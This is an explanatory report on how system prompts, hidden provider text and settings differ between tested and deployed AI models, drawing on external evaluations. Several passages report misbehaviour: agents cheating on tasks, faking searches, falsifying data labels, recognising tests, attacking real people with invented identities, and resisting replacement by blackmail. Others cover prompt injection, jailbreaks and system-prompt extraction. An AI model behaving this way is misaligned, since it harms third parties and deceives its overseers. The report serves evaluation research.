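# System prompts and production configuration in external testing of AI models

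## What surrounds a model when the public uses it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train these models and offer them in two main ways. Most people use a model through a chat app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back.

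A chat app surrounds the model with things like instructions that the user never sees, search tools, remembered facts and filters. The production configuration is everything around the model in a live product. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the same distinction about OpenAI's own products, where the system that people use includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model.

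Researchers and government institutes outside the company publish findings on how capable a model is or how easily it gives dangerous help. If they tested the model through the API, their setup may have been quite different from the app on people's phones, so their findings may not apply to the app. A configuration gap is any difference between the setup that somebody tested and the setup that the public uses.

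### One question typed into a chat app

Suppose a woman types "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" into a chat app. The main steps that follow are common across apps, though their order and detail vary and companies publish only some of this information.

The app places a system prompt before her question. This is a set of instructions from the developer or the deployer (a company that builds a product on a model, often somebody else's), and it stays in force for the whole conversation. It might set the tone, give today's date and tell the model how to handle medical questions. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of what system prompts contain and how users feel about them, most providers keep these texts confidential and instruct the model not to reveal them.

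The tool descriptions come next. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, a message placed before the conversation lists each tool, what it does and what the model must write to call it. The app may also add facts from earlier chats. If the woman named her tablets last month, the app may include that name now, which helps because the answer depends partly on which tablets she takes.

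The user's message comes only after this. In a long conversation, some of the earlier text may be missing. ChatGPT, for example, cuts the history when it grows too long for the model and keeps the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

Some software also chooses which model will answer, a step called routing. A company might send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, describes another kind of routing. When the safety filters on Claude Fable 5.1 decline a request, the programmer's software can have it retried on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, so the answer comes from a different model than the one first requested.

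The chosen model now writes its reply, often after a stretch of reasoning that the user does not see. If it calls the search tool, its message goes to the search program instead of the screen. The app runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message that ends its turn, so one question can take several calls. The software that runs this loop is a harness, the code around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries so that it can carry out a task.

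Filters may check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. Other safeguards include refusals that the developer has trained into the model, rules in the system prompt, and monitors that check traffic for misuse or misbehaviour. If nothing blocks the reply, the app formats and displays it, usually without the model's reasoning and with little or no detail about its searches.

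### The same question through the API

A tester who sends the same sentence through the API without adding a system prompt, tools or special settings gets the API defaults. The sample requests in OpenAI's guide to reasoning models contain little more than the model's name, a setting for how much it should think, and the user's message. *Create a Message* explains that the system prompt is optional in Anthropic's API too.

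The model receives only the ibuprofen question. It cannot look anything up, and it has no information about which tablets the woman takes and no instructions on how the app handles medical questions. It may still answer well, but a tester who grades that answer is grading one that no user of the app would have seen.

"Nothing added" means only that the tester added nothing. The provider still fills in a default for every setting the tester leaves out, and it may insert its own text. Some safeguards also keep running. Claude Fable 5.1 has safety classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and disallowed) on API calls, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers that the company monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment.

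| Part | Chat app | API with nothing added |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's own, usually unseen | None from the tester; the provider may insert text |
| Tools | Often web search, code execution and others | None |
| Memory and custom instructions | Often present | None |
| User message | The question | The same question |
| Routing | The app or the user picks the model, and the app may switch | The tester names the model; at Anthropic, a retry on another model happens only if the tester sets it up |
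| Sampling and effort | The company's choice, sometimes with a switch for the user | The provider's defaults for that model |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, system-prompt rules, filters, monitors | Trained refusals, and some filters and monitors |
| What comes back | A formatted answer | Plain text with technical data, such as why the model stopped and how many tokens it used |

### Whose instructions win

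When several parties write instructions into one conversation, the instructions can conflict. Suppose a pharmacy builds a chat assistant on an OpenAI model and tells it to discuss only orders and opening hours. A customer then asks about ibuprofen. The pharmacy's instruction outranks the customer's, so the model should decline, although the same model would answer the question through an API call with no system prompt.

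OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command, and it has five levels of authority:

- **Root** rules stand in the Model Spec itself. No message can override them, and most are prohibitions, for instance on contributing to catastrophic risks.
- **System** rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
- **Developer** instructions come from the customers who build on the API.
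- **User** instructions come from the person typing.
- **Guidelines** are defaults that give way even to a hint. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

A later message takes precedence over an earlier one at the same level. Text from tools or inside quotation marks has no authority of its own. Neumann and colleagues illustrate why with a 2024 example from Wallace and colleagues. A user asks for a basketball score, and the model searches the web. One search result contains a planted instruction to email the user's conversation history to an attacker. The model should treat that instruction as data and report the score.

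A model receives the whole conversation, including text the user cannot see, as one sequence of tokens in which each message is labeled with its source. The model has no access to the user's screen. It follows the hidden text because OpenAI fine-tunes its models (trains them further) on conversations in this format and trains them to follow the ranking. This lets a business offer a model to the public and expect its rules to hold whatever users type. Obedience is still a trained tendency with exceptions, and OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

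In everyday use, and in what follows, a system prompt is any instruction text placed before the conversation, whether the model's developer or a deployer wrote it. OpenAI's ranking, however, distinguishes its own system messages from its customers' developer messages, which rank lower. So if OpenAI sends certain text as a system message in ChatGPT, and a tester pastes the exact text into an API call, it ranks one level lower there. These details come from the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the main changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, not the ranking.

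### Sampling settings and reasoning effort

Two people who type the same question into the same app can get different answers, because the model draws each token at random from a weighted list. Sampling settings control that draw. The best known is temperature, written T. The model gives every candidate token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

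Here p_i is the probability of token i, and the sum is over all candidates. Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring candidate more likely to be drawn, and its probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero.

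Temperature affects how often a tester sees rare behaviour. If the third candidate is the opening of a harmful answer, a tester who asks ten times has a 61% chance of seeing it at least once at T = 1, but only a 15% chance at T = 0.5. A related setting, top_p, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share and discards the rest. With top_p at 0.9 and T at 1, the harmful opening would never appear, because the first two candidates have a combined probability of 0.91.

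Testers have less control over temperature and top_p than they used to. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, resells access to older Claude models, and its *Request and Response* gives them a temperature range of 0 to 1, with a default of 1. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets temperature or top_p to anything but the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many providers. OpenAI tells programmers to remove both settings whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does.

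Providers instead offer a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. OpenAI lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though some models accept only a few of them. Anthropic has five, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model still thinks about hard enough problems, but less than at higher effort. A Claude model on low effort also makes fewer tool calls.

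Testers can easily overlook default effort levels, which differ between models. Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high effort unless the request specifies another level, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol runs at medium. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high but its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, defaults to medium, so a tester who leaves the setting blank compares the two at different levels. Choosing the same level for both models does not fully solve this problem. Anthropic warns that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5.

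### Three ways to set up a test

External evaluators are people or bodies outside the developer that test its model, with or without its cooperation. Better-known ones include METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. They choose or write tasks, run the model on them and score the results. They also need to read samples of the transcripts, because scores can mislead. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists the usual causes, including models that exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse the task, or saw the answers in training. Evaluators' access varies. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo records of its models' reasoning since GPT-5, while many academics have only the access any customer can buy.

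An evaluator with a model to test has three broad setups to choose from, and real tests often mix them.

Testing at the API defaults is cheap and quick, and other people can repeat it as long as the provider doesn't change the model or its defaults. But it leaves out nearly everything the app adds.

Evaluators can test the production configuration by using the app itself or by rebuilding what surrounds the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends accessing the system the way its users do and reproducing its tools, filters, memory and connections to outside services. This advice suits evaluators the company has invited, because others can use the app but have to guess much of what a rebuilt copy should contain.

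A setup built for strong elicitation aims instead to draw out the strongest performance, or the worst behaviour, that a model can produce. For capability tests, OpenAI recommends the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. A harness that tracks progress and retries failed steps may by itself let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler one. Some evaluators also receive a safeguards-off version, in which the developer has reduced or removed refusals or filters so that they do not mask what the model can do. For the ibuprofen question, strong elicitation might mean maximum effort, a drug database and several attempts. The result would show how good the model's medical advice can get, but not the quality of the advice that the woman received on her phone.

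Testers can also start elicitation from a live product. OpenAI now asks outside capability testers to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, and not only through what it calls "a stripped-down model interface". It reasons that a capability test should give the model at least the harness that its users are likely to have.

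## Is a plain API call free of hidden instructions?

A plain API call is not always free of hidden instructions. Some providers put their own text ahead of whatever the customer sends, so the model may receive instructions even when the tester leaves the system prompt empty. API defaults are therefore also a configuration chosen by the provider, and the tester may be unable to read all of it or switch it off.

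### The hidden text in GPT-5 calls

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, describes two calls to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 15 August 2025. In the first, he sent only the words "current date", and the model returned "2025-08-15". GPT-5 could not have learned that date in training, because a model's training data stops before its release, so hidden text in the call must have supplied it. In the second, he added the system prompt "speak french", and GPT-5 gave the same date in French, which shows that his instruction took effect without displacing the hidden text.

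GPT-5 resists requests to reveal that text, but another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to print what appears to be the same message. It gives the date and describes the model as an assistant accessed through an API. It sets a "desired oververbosity" of 3, on a scale from 1 (only the minimum needed) to 10 (as much detail as possible), and developers and users can override this. It ends with the line "Juice: 64", which users take to be a value for reasoning effort.

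Settings like these could affect a test. If a tester grades the answer to the ibuprofen question for completeness, an instruction to be brief may make the model omit a warning it would include in a longer reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, warns that health benchmarks can reward longer answers. On one of them, HealthBench, OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

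Text that a user has coaxed out of a model is not fully reliable, because a model pressed to reveal its instructions can invent plausible ones, or drop and reword lines of the real ones. The date is the most reliable part, since GPT-5 could hardly have guessed it. The verbosity value has some support, because when Willison asked GPT-5 for its "oververbosity" setting without mentioning a number, it answered about 3 out of 10. However, a model that tends to write briefly might have guessed low anyway. Willison also found that a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT before. He suspects that Hughes's text is accurate but could not confirm it.

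A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, contains another copy with the same date. Its sentences about the API match Hughes's word for word and continue where his version breaks off, with an instruction to avoid tables and other heavy formatting unless asked for. This copy also gives a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends, of October 2024. The shared wording is probably genuine, because two people would be unlikely to get identical sentences if the model were making them up, although one may have copied from the other. The effort value appears only in Hughes's copy, so it rests on a single extraction.

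### What other models receive

OpenAI was already adding text to system messages before GPT-5. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a poster writing for the company confirms that OpenAI appends a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to the system message of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The poster explains that the model is more likely to make mistakes about events of the past year without this sentence. The poster describes such changes as rare and concedes that OpenAI should have documented this one.

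Later models seem to receive more hidden instructions. In early 2026 a user in another thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, posted text that appears to come from GPT-5.2. It sets verbosity to 3, on the same scale as GPT-5's text, but adds rules on tone. It tells the model to engage "warmly and honestly", avoid sycophantic flattery and never use phrases such as "Great question". If the text is accurate, a researcher who uses bare API calls to measure how much GPT-5.2 flatters people is testing a model that has already been instructed not to flatter them.

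The inserted text can also be wrong. *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a forum post by dmarkin, reports that GPT-5.4 gives June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, cites its system prompt as the reason and won't confirm later facts. OpenAI's documentation puts the cutoff at 31 August 2025, and another user got the model to produce news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. A tester who asks GPT-5.4 about recent events could mistake the effect of a false instruction for a lack of knowledge.

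OpenAI discloses some of the text it inserts. In both the API and ChatGPT, OpenAI places a policy in the system message that sets out which risky actions need the user's confirmation when GPT-5.5 operates a computer. API customers can customize this policy. All this evidence concerns models older than GPT-6, and it is an open question whether the GPT-6 models receive similar text. A tester can ask any model Willison's date question in a single call, but a model that cannot give the date may still have received other instructions.

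xAI is more open about its API. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found in late 2025 that xAI's public repository includes "injected prefix prompts for API-served Grok models", alongside the prompts for its products. *Grok API*, an undated third-party page about these prompts, shows a short block of core safety policies that outranks the customer's system message, which in turn outranks the user. A customer therefore cannot override the policies with a system prompt, but can at least read them, provided that the repository matches what xAI really sends.

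Less is known about Anthropic and Google. According to the Future of Life Institute, the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its apps do not apply to its API. The API could still add other instructions. The institute found no disclosure of the system prompts for Google's Gemini. Testers who leave the system prompt empty have no good reason to assume that either company's models receive no other instructions.

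### A date that exposed a simulation

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, encountered OpenAI's hidden date in September 2025. In its Vending-Bench test, a model manages a vending-machine business and emails suppliers in a simulation with its own calendar. In one run with GPT-5 mini, the simulated date was 10 August 2026, but the text from OpenAI gave 17 September 2025. The model's reasoning mentioned the conflict and included a plan to ask the user whether to simulate the later date. Other traces included the remark that "the simulation seems simplified", since suppliers would accept the model's payment details and simply deliver.

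Andon Labs concluded that the date revealed the test to the model, which then began to doubt the rest of the scenario. The first claim is convincing because the model wrote down the two dates and noted that they contradicted each other. The second is less certain. An oddly obliging supplier might have made the model suspicious even without the date, and Andon Labs shared a few traces rather than rates of suspicion with and without the date. The case shows how a hidden line can expose a test, but not how often this happens.

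Andon Labs considered using today's date in the simulation, but it wants to run the same test on future models and compare the results. It therefore sets the calendar in the future, so that a newer model will not know of events after the simulated date.

An OpenAI employee asked what would help and suggested an API parameter for overriding the date, an idea Andon Labs welcomed. The employee promised that the company would seriously consider it, but worried that adding many small options, each harmless on its own, would make the API confusing. When Andon Labs asked again, the answer was "unfortunately not soon". The API team mostly favoured the idea but had higher priorities.

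In February 2026, the developer who started the thread on injected dates was testing a scheduling agent on search results saved from a particular day, so the agent had to treat that day as the present. The developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026 and asked each for the date. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February. It explained that the developer's instruction conflicted with the system message, which it followed, as OpenAI's chain of command requires. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash all answered 6 February. Perhaps OpenAI had stopped sending GPT-5.2 a date, or the model treated the date as a default that developers may override, as its extracted text suggests. Either way, a scheduling test that compared these models would partly measure how they handle contradictory dates. GPT-5 mini's prompt would also change every day with the injected date, even if the tester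 changed nothing.

### Does an unrealistic setup give a test away?

The vending machine case is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR (2026) observed substantial evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because a model may behave better, or deliberately worse, when it suspects a test. If artificial setups cause this awareness, testers could reduce it by copying the production configuration. Most of the widely available figures that seem to support this idea compare tasks or scenarios rather than configurations.

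Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability. According to OpenAI, the model learned from the context that a high score might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. However, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being tested in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% when the incentive to underperform was absent and 22.1% across all of Apollo's tests. In some samples, the model identified the test as a sandbagging evaluation. The two conditions differed in the incentive but not in whether the model had ChatGPT's prompt or tools, so a conspicuous story can alert a model by itself.

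Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, compares how often the model behind the Meta AI app suspects a test on public and internal benchmarks. The summary gives 19.8% of samples for the public benchmarks and 2.0% for the internal ones, while the detailed chapter gives 17.6% and 1.0%. The lower pair is probably right, because averaging the chapter's individual results yields 17.6% for the six public benchmarks and 0.9% for the three internal tests. Meta suggests that the model may have seen discussions of the public benchmarks in its training data, or that the internal scenarios looked more realistic. Both groups of tests used the same fixed system prompt, which is much shorter than the app's, so the figures don't show whether the app's own prompt would have made the model less suspicious.

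The task alone seems able to greatly change how often a model suspects it is being tested. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the rate of suspicion ranges from 0.8% of samples on a sycophancy test to 75.0% on Agentic Misalignment, in which an AI agent at a simulated company can avoid replacement only by doing harm, such as blackmail. On that test, the model did harm in 0.3% of the runs where it voiced suspicion and 4.1% of the runs where it did not. If the suspicion caused the difference, the test made the model look safer than it is. Meta cautions that something else about those runs may explain both the suspicion and the good behaviour.

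All these rates count only the suspicions that a model puts into words. Apollo noted about GPT-5.6 Sol, in a passage quoted by the trade news site Forkast, that a falling rate could mean less awareness or awareness that is "less visible to evaluators".

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, come much closer to isolating the effect of the setup, because they changed it and kept the tasks the same. Their team at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding agents inside an AI company. They began with Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. Its conversations were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and plainly fake outputs. So the team intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends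 to the API. They copied its tools, its pattern of requests and its way of managing long conversations, and wrote a detailed system prompt.

To check the rebuilt setup, they recorded their colleagues' real sessions with Claude Code, had a model summarize each one as a task, and ran those tasks through the setup. They then showed Claude models a real session next to a simulated one and asked which came from a test. Most of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, scored 62%.

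The team also ran the sabotage scenarios in both the original Petri and the rebuilt setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the Petri version more test-like 74% of the time, and every model in the comparison voiced suspicion less often in the rebuilt version. The setup is the likely cause here, but the rebuild changed the prompt, the tools and the simulated results together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the system prompt contributed.

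Models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary sessions. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of the scenarios without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, and for Sonnet 4.5 the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%. A request to help make AI models less protective of themselves is unusual in any setting. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion would matter little if the same requests also came up in deployment, since the model would be just as suspicious there. This argument offers little reassurance about high-stakes tasks that models do not yet perform in deployment.

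### Tests built from real conversations

Another approach uses real conversations instead of invented tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave once released. After the release, OpenAI grades real traffic in the same way and compares the result with the forecast. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

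They measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways, on real traffic and on a mix of traditional safety and capability tests:

| Sign of awareness | Real ChatGPT traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call, shown the conversation, labels it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
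| The model reasons about how somebody will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, the replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. The wide gap between real traffic and traditional tests cannot be attributed to configuration alone, because the content differs too. The model that labelled the conversations relied mostly on obvious clues that a production system prompt would not hide, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

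The replays also predicted behaviour fairly well. They correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where a misbehaviour's real rate changed by at least half between models. In the categories where a comparison was possible, they were right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that its models had previously handled badly. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, partly because many rates barely changed.

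The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the source of conversations were the same, the remaining differences from real traffic had to come mainly from the environment around the model. That environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect copy of it the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that it generated the replays with different software from the live product's, and has since fixed this. A configuration gap was therefore enough to hide most cases of a known misbehaviour even from people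 inside OpenAI with full access to the product.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change files, websites and other things outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with Codex. When a judge model compared real and simulated continuations side by side, it initially mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the simulating model had the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The starting point stayed the same and only the simulated environment improved, so the gain in realism came from the setup. OpenAI used an early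 form of this method on GPT-5.5 and found slightly more misbehaviour than in GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor.

Outsiders have no such logs, but they can use public ones such as WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three GPT-5 models. On average the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic, and they were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. Outsiders also usually can't read the model's reasoning. When the grader couldn't read it either, the average error for misalignment grew from 2.5 to 3.1, though a difference of this size could be chance. WildChat supplies only realistic user messages, so an external evaluator who replays them through an API must still choose a system prompt and tools, and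 accept whatever text the provider inserts.

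## Which configurations have outside testers used?

Outside testers have often used configurations unavailable to the public. Cooperating developers usually give them API access, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed, and the testers bring their own tasks and harness. Groups without the developer's help use the public API or the app. Published reports usually name the model and often describe the tools, but they seldom include the system prompt.

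### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a cooperating developer can provide. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint (the finished version of the model) and to a version that does not refuse requests, which OpenAI calls "railfree". METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up its Codex harness.

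To estimate the model's 50% time horizon, METR ran its software tasks in its own ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and starts again. The 50% time horizon is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in that harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depends heavily on how it treats cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

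METR also believes that the harness prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If that is right, the 11.3-hour figure partly reflects METR's own prompts, and the same model might have scored differently with the instructions that Codex users get. METR does not report results for different prompts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

METR also leaves out details that another group would need to repeat the test. It does not publish the system prompt, the reasoning effort or the sampling settings. It also does not specify which of the two versions produced the estimates, or whether it ran the tasks in Codex as well after receiving the guide.

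Confidentiality may explain some of these omissions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood their review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based mainly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The ReAct setup therefore affects this conclusion less than it affects the time horizon. METR had used a similar mix of evidence for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements of that model were not misleading.

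### Cyberattack tests by the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated company networks. At the end of April 2026, it announced that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network had no active defences. The result therefore shows what GPT-5.5 can do once it is inside an unprotected network, and attacking a company that watches for intruders would be harder.

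A score labeled only "Mythos Preview" doesn't identify which version of the model AISI tested. AISI later ran a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview on the same network, which it calls The Last Ones, and that checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 this time. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance in ten attempts. But the newer Mythos checkpoint also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

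AISI measured GPT-5.5's hacking ability in the network runs. It also tested the model's safeguards, which requires a different configuration because the filters must be switched on. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past safeguards across many requests. OpenAI says the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including in tasks with many steps.

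AISI deliberately removes some protections for capability tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models each tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on one of two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to learn what a capable attacker could achieve with these models. It describes such choices as common practice in the field.

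In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

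The public could not have used either model in this configuration, so 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often customers' agents would do such things. A mistake in the prompt also contributed, because in a number of runs it led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The missing filters and open internet made the actions possible but do not fully explain why the agents chose them.

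Because of the incident, AISI will also require a justification each time it allows internet access in a cyber test, instead of allowing it by default. It is building finer network controls and monitors that can block an action during a test. Its future scores may therefore come from a more restricted environment than its earlier ones.

### Two institutes test ChatGPT Agent

A year earlier, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI released it in July 2025 to let ChatGPT operate a browser and a virtual computer on a user's behalf. The testing, which OpenAI described in September 2025, involved two very different kinds of access to the product.

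CAISI received early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release. It found two new security flaws. By combining them with an attack on the AI itself, an attacker could, under certain conditions, take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testing the model alone through plain API calls could not have found this problem, because there would have been no browser session to take over.

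AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without certain guardrails, internal policy documents and the safety monitor's reasoning. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could look for weaknesses in the others. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

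Taking a system apart like this finds weaknesses faster, but a flaw in one layer may not get an attacker past all of them. Testers have to attack the product with every layer switched on to learn whether the whole thing would fail. AISI described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic that September as voluntary, so its access and the terms depend on what each company agrees to.

### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

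Several organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in different configurations, so these tests give an unusually wide view of current practice. Most of what follows is OpenAI's summary of the testers' work, taken from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gives no system prompt or sampling settings for any of these tests.

AISI built a new test based on the kind of behaviour seen in real incidents. It gives the model a hard cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to be on by accident. The model cannot reach a real network. As in AISI's sabotage tests, other models simulate all the tools through a version of Petri.

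Astra performed malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI edited the instructions to rule it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). A tester who reported only the first figure would give a very different impression of the model from one who reported only the second.

AISI found that Astra carries out unauthorised attacks of the kind simulated in AISI's tests more often than previous OpenAI models, but OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour had the opposite result. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a shortcut in the surrounding test software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases at maximum effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra respects boundaries better than its predecessor.

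Both findings can be true. OpenAI planted its shortcut inside the test infrastructure, while AISI simulated the open internet with its many outside targets. OpenAI also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, although it did not build training tasks for this test. Together, the results suggest that Astra learned to avoid some violations but not all of them.

A model may also recognize that a simulated network is not real. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as simulated, the results are much weaker evidence about real networks. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It pointed out that models in earlier incidents had acted after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated.

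AISI also found that the API often left out the summaries of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI could read the raw reasoning in at least some of its tests, but an outside tester who depended on the summaries would have lost most of the evidence about why the model acted.

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research had only three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. Apollo ran it in six simulated environments. In one, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo does not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model is aligned. Astra's reasoning contained signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples at "xhigh" effort and 50.6% at "max".

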